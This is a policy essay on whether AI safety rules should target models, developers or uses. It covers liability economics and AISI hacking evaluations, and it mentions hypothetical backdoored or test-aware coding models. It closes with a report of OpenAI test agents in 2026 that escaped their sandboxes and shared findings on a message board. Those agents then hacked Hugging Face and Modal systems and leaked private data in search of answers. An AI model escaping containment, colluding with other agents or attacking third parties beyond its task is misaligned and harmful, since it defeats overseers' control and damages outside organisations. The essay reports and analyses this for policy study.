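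total loss = C + W × L²

Suppose an engineer measures C as 100 watts and W as 500 watts. At half load the transformer will waste 100 + 500 × 0.25, or 225 watts, and at a quarter load about 131 watts. With these two measurements, the engineer can predict the losses at every load, including loads nobody has tried, because the theory explains where the losses come from.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety tests work only when a causal theory connects the result to later behaviour, and that AI has no such theory. Its main example is a car crash test. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30. Nobody can reason this way about a language model, which learns billions of weights from statistical patterns that may have nothing to do with the task.

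They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a list of requests. The toy should refuse to help a child build a bomb but explain how to put up a tent. If every dangerous request on the list contains the word "help", the toy could pass by refusing whenever it sees that word. It would then answer a child who typed "provide instructions for building a bomb". Real systems have made errors of this kind. One learned to say yes to any question that began "Do you see a", and a home assistant told a ten-year-old who wanted a challenge to touch a live plug with a penny. They argue that a longer list would not solve the problem, because developers keep adjusting models until the models pass.

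The contrast with older products is slightly overstated. In the 1990s, airbags that met the high-speed crash standard killed children and small adults in low-speed collisions because the test had not covered people sitting too close to the airbag. Doctors also used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked. Testing a representative sample of cases can partly replace theory if future cases resemble the tested ones. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that no regulation rests on a perfect theory, but reply that engineers can correct a theory of cars or drugs after a failure, while deep learning has no theory to correct. Their argument is most persuasive for models that face new situations or users trying to defeat the safeguards.

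Their argument is also about proving that a model is safe, which is harder than finding that it is dangerous. If a model breaks into a well-protected computer during a test, the developer knows that it can do so, whatever the mechanism. The developer learns much less if the model fails. A law can therefore sensibly require precautions after a bad result without treating a good result as proof of safety. Duties to secure model weights or report incidents don't require any predictive test.

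Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators should ignore a model's internals and write rules for each use. They agree with Perault on regulating use, but want far heavier rules. For uses where a malfunction would be too serious, such as medical devices or border control, they would forbid AI to act without active human oversight, however well it had scored. For lower-risk uses such as games and spam filters, they would require warning labels. They also reject relying on punishment after the fact, because punishing an AI system does not reform it. Their example is thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before regulators demanded stricter trials.

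## Is danger a property of the model or of its use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend Perault's premise that harm occurs only when somebody uses a model more carefully than he does. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024, they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how someone will use it. Ng's comparison with motors makes a similar point. Narayanan and Kapoor add a reason specific to misuse, that a model can't detect the purpose of its output.

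### A persuasive email

Suppose someone asks a model to write an email reminding an accountant that a report is due at five o'clock and asking her to open the attached budget. The email is ordinary office correspondence if her manager sends it, but the same words are phishing if a criminal sends them with an attachment that installs malicious software. The harm is in the attachment, which the criminal has no reason to show the model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model can be kept from writing phishing emails only by keeping it from writing emails at all.

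Better training would not solve this. Developers may eventually fix jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, but the criminal in this example doesn't need one. A propagandist can likewise ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

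They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. They still think a developer can reasonably block all nude images, because that inconveniences users much less than blocking all emails would. So the case against safeguards in the model depends partly on how many harmless requests the safeguards would block, which varies by subject.

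The argument also depends on the model having little context. An agent that reads the attachment, finds Priya's address and sends the message has much more context than a chatbot that only drafts the text. A careful criminal could still divide the job into innocent-looking requests, so the extra context would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Narayanan and Kapoor are also writing mainly about misuse, and they say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and other unintended failures.

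### Rules with no common aim

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that one law can sensibly cover programs that screen job applicants, borrowers or tenants, because they all help someone make decisions about people and raise the same concerns about fairness and transparency.

Besides screening tenants, a general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce code. The stories may be unsuitable for children, the documents may contain invented facts, and the code may have security flaws. Wang and colleagues argue that no single regulatory aim covers all these uses. A legislator who wants one rule for the whole model has to base it on features the uses share, which are mostly technical, such as the model's size or training compute. Those features are easy to measure but are poor indicators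 of most harms. A compute threshold could miss a small model that spreads misinformation and catch a large one used for climate research.

Rules triggered by technical criteria also encourage evasion. EU law on genetically modified crops targets recombinant DNA, so seed companies turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation. They got crops with similar commercial traits, and Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that these crops may be at least as risky as those made with recombinant DNA.

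This is a convincing case against using one rule on models to prevent every kind of harm, but a legislator may only want to prevent a few very serious ones. Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers as a last resort, on three conditions:

- Rules that ignore the technology are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
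- The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

They discuss biological weapons and loss of control over AI as risks where a response after the fact might come too late. Regulators could then use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, and test those models for something closer to the harm. Wang and colleagues doubt that such examinations are reliable, because later training, prompts and working practices change how a model behaves.

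### Why nobody can guarantee a released model

A June 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 would have required developers to give assurances, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability. It would also have held them responsible for altered versions unless the alteration used more than 25% of the original training compute. In *Politicians can't change math*, Jeremy Howard (2024) argues that nobody can give such an assurance for a model whose weights other people can obtain. Anyone who has the weights can change them, he writes, and changing less than 0.1% of them can completely alter the model's behaviour.

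He compares the draft to a law that makes microwave manufacturers promise that their ovens will stay harmless after owners modify them by up to a quarter. Manufacturers would stop selling ovens, and people would have to take their food to a microwaving service. AI developers would similarly keep their weights private and sell access.

His best example, from *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), is the Chinese open-weight model Qwen 2. Its answers about Taiwan and the detention camps in Xinjiang repeated the Chinese government's positions. Other developers then trained it further, for about 0.03% of the original training time. The new version's answers called Taiwan a sovereign state and described the detention of an estimated one million people.

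Howard is right that a developer can't guarantee the safety of an open-weight model, but the final version of SB 1047 required only reasonable care. The Qwen example shows a change in what a model will say, not in what it can do. A little training can remove a refusal, but adding a difficult skill that the original training left out may take much more work, even though starting from the existing weights saves a lot of effort.

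A developer who is about to publish weights should test the model with its safeguards removed, since some recipients will remove them. Howard would leave release unregulated. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), he argues that nearly all academic AI research, including safety research, depends on open-source software, and that restrictions would concentrate control in a few large companies. The benefits of open release may well justify publishing most models, but they have to be weighed against what a particular model can do. The fact that people can change a model's weights doesn't settle whether it should be published.

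### Models behind a company's interface

The impossibility argument doesn't apply in the same way when a company keeps the weights on its own servers, because customers can't edit the model and the company can filter requests and answers. Howard himself suggests that developers could be responsible for how others use a model as long as nobody has changed it.

The company also sees more than one request at a time. A single reminder to Priya looks innocent, but 4,000 similar reminders to accountants at different firms do not. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to identify misuse afterwards from an account's whole history than to build that judgement into the model. In 2024 they had little reliable evidence of how well this monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little about it.

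These safeguards aren't guarantees either. Customers find jailbreaks, and a thief who copies the weights can alter them as freely as if the company had published them. A duty to secure the weights therefore protects all the other safeguards.

Howard's proposal is broader than the slogan "regulate use". He distinguishes releasing a model's weights from deploying a system, by which he means running the model so that its output affects something. He would regulate deployment, and he sees no safety reason to treat internal deployment differently from external deployment. He also counts a model as deployed if its developer connects it to outside systems during training. Such a law would cover many activities inside an AI laboratory that Perault would probably call development.

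### What training fixes and users cannot see

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use. It calls blanket statements that exclude either kind unhelpful. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two traditions. Safety engineers usually assess a system in its setting, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. Frontier AI researchers tend to study problems that aren't tied to one setting, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

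Some of these abilities come largely from training. The model underlying a hiring program may be able to find flaws in software, even though the employer who bought the program didn't teach it to. Tools and computing budgets affect how much of this ability appears, but every unaltered copy of the model starts with the same ability.

Training can also leave defects that customers have little chance of finding. Suppose a coding model inserts a security flaw only when a file mentions a particular bank. A hospital could test the model for months and see nothing wrong. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would be even harder to catch. The developer might also miss both problems, but it has the weights, the training records and earlier versions to compare. A rule on use that made the hospital responsible for finding such defects would give the job to a party less able to do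 it than the developer.

### Hacking tests in 2026

Advanced hacking is probably the best example of a capability that is dangerous in many contexts, because nearly every large organisation depends on networked computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this capability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release it to the public. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, the company feared that attackers would use the model to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic instead gave early access to large companies, the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations responsible for critical software, so they could fix their systems first.

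AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran the model on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

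AISI then tested a newer version of the model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and published the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In December it reported on a much harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Range | Runs solved | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Weak, nobody responding |
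| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Weak, nobody responding |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower, an industrial network | 3 of 10 | Weak, nobody responding |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Weak, nobody responding |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | Hardened, nobody responding |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | Hardened, nobody responding |
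| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Hardened, nobody responding |

Zero Energy, an AISI cyber range, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers separated the corporate, management and research networks, added automated protection to the computers, and did not plant a route for an attacker to find. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to obtain the stored form of an administrator's password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

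Some test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. No security staff were watching the network, one Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent security updates. A badly configured router also let the models pose as computers inside the network, so they started closer to their target than AISI had intended. But the models had no internet access, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. According to Mynet's *GPT-6.2 Astra'dan 'ürküten' başarı*, OpenAI says that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has tighter safeguards than the one AISI tested, and that customers who want fuller access must pass further checks.

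AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against reading them as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as adding that they don't show a model could evade a capable security team. The two statements are compatible, because better tools or a human partner could make the same models more effective, while an alert security team could still stop them.

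AISI had three models attempt the same attack on the same network. One failed every time and two succeeded in every completed run, so the difference lay in the models. Whether this ability does harm still depends on its use, since a company could run the same attack on its own network to find weaknesses. But officials can see that such a model calls for precautions without knowing who will use it.

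Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this kind of result in 2024, when they wanted testers to give early warning if models became able to automate a complex attack, so that defenders could prepare. After Zero Energy, the NCSC advised organisations to fix flaws within hours and to take old systems offline if they can't monitor them, which fits this approach. But an early warning is most useful if somebody tests the model before release, and a law can ensure this only by placing a duty on the developer.

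### Marginal risk

A model's score on a cyber range doesn't show its marginal risk, because people could already break into networks without it. As a formula:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

Suppose that 10 criminal groups attack hospitals each year, each has a 5% chance of success, and a successful attack does £2 million of damage. Expected damage is 10 × 0.05 × £2 million, or £1 million a year. If a new model brings in 30 more groups and raises each group's chance of success to 10%, expected damage rises to £8 million, so the model's marginal risk is £7 million a year. But if a rival's model has already raised expected damage to £7 million, the new one adds only £1 million.

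Estimates of marginal risk therefore depend heavily on the baseline. If every developer compares its model with the latest rival, each release may look nearly harmless while total damage keeps rising. A regulator should also ask how much damage there would be without any of these models. The estimate must include defensive uses, and a model that helps hospitals repair their systems could have a negative marginal risk.

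Narayanan, Kapoor and others developed a framework that Perault and his colleagues could once have cited in support of waiting until marginal risk is better understood. It rated the marginal risk of open models as low for automated discovery of software flaws, but substantial for intimate images made without consent. The finding on software flaws is now a poor guide to frontier models. AISI notes that two years before its April report, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks.

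Supporters of development-based rules also lack important evidence, because AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. A skilled team might have broken into Zero Energy without them. The added risk may come mainly from price, since an attacker who can attempt a break-in for a few hundred dollars can attempt many more.

The case for withholding Mythos Preview also looks weaker once a rival model of similar ability is on sale, because withholding it then prevents less harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' observation that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results partly support the sceptics, since GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview, but only half as often as the newer one.

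AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI thinks that open-weight models could be about as capable as the Astra models in 2027. Rules on closed models may then give defenders only a few extra months to prepare. Publishing the weights of such a model could still add considerable risk even when an equally capable closed model is already on sale, because attackers would get a copy without monitoring or safeguards.

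### Capability, propensity and context

Much of the disagreement comes from using "danger" to mean three different things. A model's capability is what someone can get it to do if they try. Its propensity is what it tends to do, including things nobody asked for. Context is everything around the model, such as who is running it, which tools it has, and how well the target can defend itself.

Zero Energy measured capability, because AISI told the models to break in. A model can score highly on such a test and never attack anything unprompted. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a different evaluation, in which propensity, or what a model tends to do unprompted, became an issue because agents exceeded the limits of their task and took action against real people.

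Rules on use mainly address the context in which a model is used. A fraud prosecutor can find out who sent Priya the email and what was in the attachment, which no test at the developer's offices could reveal. An employer's impact assessment can also detect some propensities, such as a tendency to favour certain applicants in that job. But neither fraud law nor an impact assessment can remove a hacking capability from a model already in circulation.

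Development-based rules can target capability directly, since a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test what the model can do, or postpone its release. The developer can also test for propensity, but less reliably, because a model may behave differently outside the test. A duty to secure the weights limits the contexts in which the model can be used, without changing its capability or propensity. If the developer sells access, rules on monitoring and vetting customers also give it some control over context.

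Publishing the weights gives up most of that control. It also makes tests of propensity much less informative, because a recipient can train away a refusal as easily as other developers changed Qwen 2's answers about Taiwan. Tests of capability with the safeguards removed remain more informative, although later training and better tools may still make the model more capable than it was when tested.

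## Who should carry the duty, and before or after harm?

Perault's claim that existing law already covers harmful use depends on two assumptions. The first is that whenever AI does serious harm, somebody has broken a law or can at least be sued. The second is that the prospect of punishment or damages makes people careful enough beforehand.

### Malware and intent

On the podcast AI + a16z in January 2026, Jai Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal and policy officer and a former prosecutor, compared AI models with malware. He said that writing malware is not a crime in the United States, but using it to compromise other people's computers is. Security testers write similar code to find weaknesses in a client's network, so the code alone may not show whether its author means harm.

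The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, largely supports him. The Act makes it an offence to knowingly transmit a program, code or command and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorisation (GovInfo). The Ninth Circuit's *15.27 Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model jury instruction, requires prosecutors to prove both the transmission and the intent. Berris (2020), an attorney at the Congressional Research Service, lists seven kinds of conduct that the Act prohibits. The list leaves out writing malware but includes trafficking in passwords, so the Act covers some suppliers who never break into anything themselves.

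Malware authors can also go to prison for helping their customers commit crimes. In 2018 a federal court sentenced Taylor Huddleston, an Arkansas programmer, to 33 months for aiding computer intrusions. He had developed and sold a remote-access program called NanoCore, knowing that some buyers planned to use it to break into computers.

American law therefore punishes toolmakers who want the crime to happen, but not most others. Developers of general-purpose models don't want their customers to hack anyone, so Ramaswamy is right that hacking law would seldom apply to them.

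But a law that depends on intent has a gap when nobody intends the harm. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a network that its user never mentioned, and neither the user nor the developer meant to cause damage. Other parts of the Act cover reckless and even accidental damage, but only by someone who intentionally gained access without authorisation. The victim might be able to sue for negligence, but prosecutors might have nobody to charge.

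Ramaswamy accepts that existing law may have gaps. He wants lawmakers to find them and fill them with laws that apply to any technology, because a rule written for language models may not fit whatever replaces those models.

### Ten thousand frauds a day

Existing law plainly covers fraud, but it is unclear whether enforcing it would be enough. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) imagines criminals using AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law regulated only use, the police would have to respond to each fraud, while the model's developer would have little or no obligation to prevent them. Ball, who also co-wrote the case for entity-based regulation, thinks it is unjust to leave the whole burden to law enforcement and therefore to taxpayers.

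At that rate, criminals would commit 3.65 million frauds a year. If an investigator could close 50 cases a year, the police would need 73,000 investigators for this crime alone. But there might be far fewer criminals than frauds. If each criminal committed 1,000 a day, the police would have to catch only ten people, which is feasible unless they live in countries that won't cooperate.

*A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from a16z, uses fraud to argue the opposite. The firm asks whether a government would prevent more fraud by prosecuting fraudsters or by making everyone who builds a tool assess how criminals might misuse it. It calls regulating development "a bank shot" because it addresses harm only indirectly, while a rule on harm addresses it directly. The firm concedes that its approach works only if agencies can enforce the law in practice.

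a16z is probably right that a written assessment would stop few frauds. But Ball has more practical measures in mind, such as monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to jailbreak. He argues that only the developer could take primary responsibility for these. A developer that sells access could close an account and stop thousands of frauds within minutes, whereas a prosecutor would need months to convict the person behind it.

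Ball also thinks prosecuting offenders should remain the main way to police illegal conduct, but he disagrees with a16z about whether developers should have duties as well.

### Shavell's four conditions

Economists compared safety rules imposed before harm with liability imposed after it long before anyone proposed AI laws. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) identifies four considerations that determine which works better.

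| Consideration | Liability works better when | Rules before harm work better when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company understands it better than officials do | Officials understand it better than the company does |
| Ability to pay | The company could pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed the company's assets |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can easily find out who harmed them | The harm is hard to trace, or takes years to appear |
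| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so courts hear few cases | Lawsuits would cost more than routine checks |

A company's ability to pay matters most for very large harms. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $50 million precaution would reduce that chance to 0.2%. The reduction in expected harm is:

(0.01 − 0.002) × $100 billion = $800 million

The precaution is worth 16 times what it costs. But a developer with $5 billion in assets can't lose more than $5 billion, however much a court orders it to pay. The amount it expects to save itself is:

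(0.01 − 0.002) × $5 billion = $40 million

A developer that considered only its own money would decline to take the precaution, because it costs $10 million more than it saves the developer. The developer would need more than $6.25 billion in assets for the precaution to be financially worthwhile.

The largest developers are worth much more than that, so they would have reason to pay. They might still do too little about larger risks. If the possible harm were $2 trillion, the same reduction in risk would be worth $16 billion to society, but a company with $100 billion in assets would spend at most $800 million on it.

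A low chance of losing a lawsuit has a similar effect. A company with $10 billion in assets would expect to save $80 million from the original precaution if victims were certain to win. If victims had only an even chance, the expected saving would fall to $40 million, and the company would not take the precaution. Victims of AI fraud may struggle to win because they may not know which model the criminal used, or whether the criminal used one at all.

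These calculations leave out other reasons for care, such as a company's reputation and its managers' fear of losing their jobs. A government could also require developers to carry insurance, and insurers would then charge careless companies more. But few insurers would cover a $100 billion loss.

a16z's best argument concerns knowledge. Ramaswamy says that nobody in 1998 could have foreseen how people would use and misuse social media, so lawmakers should act once risks have emerged. His colleague Casado cites the Berkeley security researcher Dawn Song's view that AI's marginal risk is still an open research question. This is a good reason to avoid detailed technical standards, since officials would largely be guessing. A duty to test a model and report the results makes fewer demands on officials' knowledge, and it gives them information that the developer might otherwise keep to itself.

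Waiting for risks to emerge is also more reasonable when the first accidents are likely to be small. Casado partly accepts this. He would consider rules on development if someone showed that a system posed a new kind of risk and could not be contained, but in January 2026 he said nobody had shown this.

In the working-paper version of his article, Shavell (1983) concluded that the government should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. He also thought liability and regulation would often work best together. A legislature could require basic precautions against catastrophe and leave smaller harms to the courts, which would keep compliance costs down.

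### Limits on developers' liability

Shavell's comparison assumes that liability puts pressure on the party able to reduce the risk. a16z wants to weaken that pressure on developers in several ways:

- Courts would presume that the user is liable for illegal output that he prompted, unless the fault clearly lay with the developer, for example because it had deliberately designed a product to commit wrongdoing.
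- Legislators would consider capping damages, and barring claims made more than a set time after a product's release.
- Each defendant would pay only in proportion to its share of the fault.

Suppose a swindler takes $1 million from a pensioner, and a court finds him 90% responsible and the developer 10%. The developer would pay $100,000. If the swindler had already spent the money, the pensioner would recover nothing more. A damages cap could have a larger effect. With a cap of $1 billion, the $50 million precaution in the earlier example would save even the richest developer at most $8 million.

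These proposals are hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough, since they would change that law in developers' favour. a16z reports that plaintiffs are already suing developers for failing to account for how users might misuse their tools. If courts accept those claims, existing law will burden developers more than Perault's position suggests. If courts reject them, victims will have to seek compensation from users, who may be unable to pay.

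a16z has a serious reason for wanting limits. Courts and economists often favour putting liability on the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply. a16z acknowledges the appeal of applying this principle to developers, because users can't rewrite a model's weights. But it argues that developers would respond with crude restrictions that make the product worse for millions of honest users. Developers might refuse whole categories of question, for example, or make people choose from fixed prompts. In its view, startups would suffer most because they can't afford years of litigation.

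Like Ng's argument about motors, this argument is less persuasive against liability for carelessness than against liability for every misuse. To judge carelessness, a court can ask whether a safer design was affordable and would have kept most of the product's benefits. a16z itself recommends this kind of test for defective designs.

Ball would also limit liability, but only for developers that choose to follow the standards of private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. They would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. This would replace some of the pressure from lawsuits with precautions taken in advance.

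But companies that couldn't pay for a catastrophe have less to gain from the protection. If the harm in the earlier example came from misuse, the developer with $5 billion in assets would face an expected liability of 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. Joining Ball's scheme would remove that liability but require the $50 million precaution, so the developer would only break even, and a company with fewer assets would do better to stay out.

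### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A rule that applies before harm can also fail if it binds the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a mathematical game. The players are a regulator, a generalist that develops a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts the model for a particular market, such as medical screening. They move in this order:

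1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model and pays for whatever safety it puts in.
4. The specialist adds more safety at its own expense, adds none, or drops out. If either company drops out, neither earns anything.
5. The companies share the revenue from the finished product.

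In the simplest version, safety is a single number, and customers pay more for a safer product. Let g be the level of safety that the generalist reaches and s the level of the finished product. If the companies split the revenue equally and every other constant is 1, then:

generalist's profit = s/2 − g²

specialist's profit = s/2 − (s − g)²

Without regulation, each company does best by contributing 0.25. The product's safety is then 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875. If the generalist contributed nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the generalist's profit would fall to 0.125.

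Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below its current 0.50. The generalist can then contribute nothing and rely on the specialist to meet the requirement alone, so the product's safety falls to 0.49. The specialist's profit falls to 0.0049, just enough to keep it in the market, while the generalist's rises to 0.245.

The loss is small in this example, but other weak rules cause larger ones. With the same formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by almost a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the generalist ignores it and safety stays at 0.50. A minimum of 0.50 or more can't backfire, because a product that meets it is at least as safe as before.

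Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. In simulations where the companies also chose how well the product performed, safety minimums set just below the level the companies would choose without regulation also backfired.

Rules on both companies can work much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. The companies could not get this result by promising each other to be careful, because once the generalist had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75, and the generalist would end up worse off than with no deal. With a rule, each company can rely on the other to do its part.

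The proof assumes that each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, although Laufer and colleagues expect similar results if costs rise faster. The model also assumes that one company's safety work can substitute for the other's, that each knows the other's costs, and that the regulator can measure safety and punish every violation. Real developers often compete for specialists' business, and one that stopped investing in safety might lose customers to a rival. Nobody has shown that a real AI rule has backfired in this way.

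The model also leaves out criminals. A hospital may comply with a safety rule to stay in business, but the fraudsters in Ball's example already ignore the law, so the results are most relevant to defects in legitimate products. They are a reason to avoid weak checklists for hospitals and employers when developers have no matching duty. A strict rule on specialists alone could still improve safety if they could afford to comply.

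Liability can lead to a similar problem. The legal scholar Nuno Garoupa and a co-author modeled accidents that either of two parties could have prevented, where neither knew the other's costs. When one party takes more care, both become less likely to owe damages, so each has an incentive to rely on the other, and both take too little care. Regulation avoids this problem in their model. A developer and a hospital could be in the same position if each expected the other to catch a dangerous error.

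### Strengthening the targets instead

Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into protecting the people and systems that attackers target. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers could justify extraordinary government action, including stopping companies from releasing some products.

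They describe three features that make an intervention extraordinary: restricting people for harm that has not yet happened, restricting people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypassing the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. A ban on releasing a model, for example, restricts the developer and all its honest customers to stop a few criminals.

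Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that bans would work for long. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that rivals can match the best models within months. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers.

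AISI's finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by only months on cyber tasks supports their view that a ban would bring only a short delay. The claim about bottlenecks is less convincing for frontier training, which still depends on scarce chips. They regard American export controls on chips as a modest measure, but one that can't hold back the spread of dangerous capabilities for long.

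Their main evidence for resilience comes from computer security. When internet worms did billions of dollars in damage, companies improved their browsers and operating systems, fixed flaws faster, and paid people who reported them. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them to great effect.

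The same approach would now mean using AI to look for weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids, many of which can't afford much security. To protect against biological attacks, governments could improve screening of synthetic DNA orders and track dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that earlier transitions were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could take major shopping sites and search engines offline. Government action to improve security might have reduced the damage. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies, legislatures and private organisations to cooperate, which the American government does badly. Restrictions on a few AI companies are tempting partly because the executive branch can impose them alone.

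Resilience also leaves open who should carry the duty. Narayanan and Kapoor count the lack of costs to AI companies as an advantage, but somebody has to pay for a hospital's new security. Ball's complaint about fraud applies here too, since developers would profit from a capability while taxpayers and potential victims paid to defend against it. One answer is that hospitals need better security anyway, because attackers will also use older tools and foreign models.

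Their objection to restricting people who are not directly responsible must also allow exceptions. A company that makes synthetic DNA is not responsible for a customer's plan to build a weapon, yet they want the company to screen orders better. Screening is easier to justify than a ban because legitimate customers can still buy DNA. The same reasoning can justify a duty to test a frontier model or protect its weights, since most honest users would be unaffected.

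Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting such duties. They consider voluntary testing before release a relatively mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. They also describe transparency and auditing requirements as common ground with people who consider AI more dangerous than they do. Their arguments are strongest against bans on release and against licences that give officials broad discretion.

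Early testing and resilience also depend on each other. If only developers have duties, hospitals may receive a warning about a new hacking capability but lack the staff or money to act on it. If governments invest only in hospitals' defences, the first attack may come before hospitals know about the capability.

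## Harm that occurs before a model is released

In January 2026, Perault asked Martin Casado how to regulate a company such as OpenAI, which builds models and also runs ChatGPT. According to a machine-generated transcript of the AI + a16z episode, Casado replied that if somebody showed a method of development to be damaging, lawmakers should forbid it. He would consider rules on development only if somebody showed that a system posed a new kind of risk and could not be contained, and until then he saw no point in them.

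Ramaswamy took a similar view. He said the discussion would be different if engineers knew they were creating Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films, but he saw a growing consensus that current methods would not lead to that.

Less than six months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's servers.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have had no access to the internet. OpenAI had turned off safeguards it applies to its commercial products to measure the models' full ability.

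OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the incident to a research model that the company never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers with safeguards, played a smaller part. Agents stuck on 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved began to look for answers elsewhere. They got past their isolation and shared their discoveries on an improvised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between 7 and 13 July.

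Some of the agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions. From 11 to 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers, took credentials for several internal systems, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. On the way, they broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for further attacks.

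The agents gained nothing from this. Most already had answers that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted, but they believed the program would also check how they had found those answers. A few agents read the message board, judged the hacking unethical and refused to join in.

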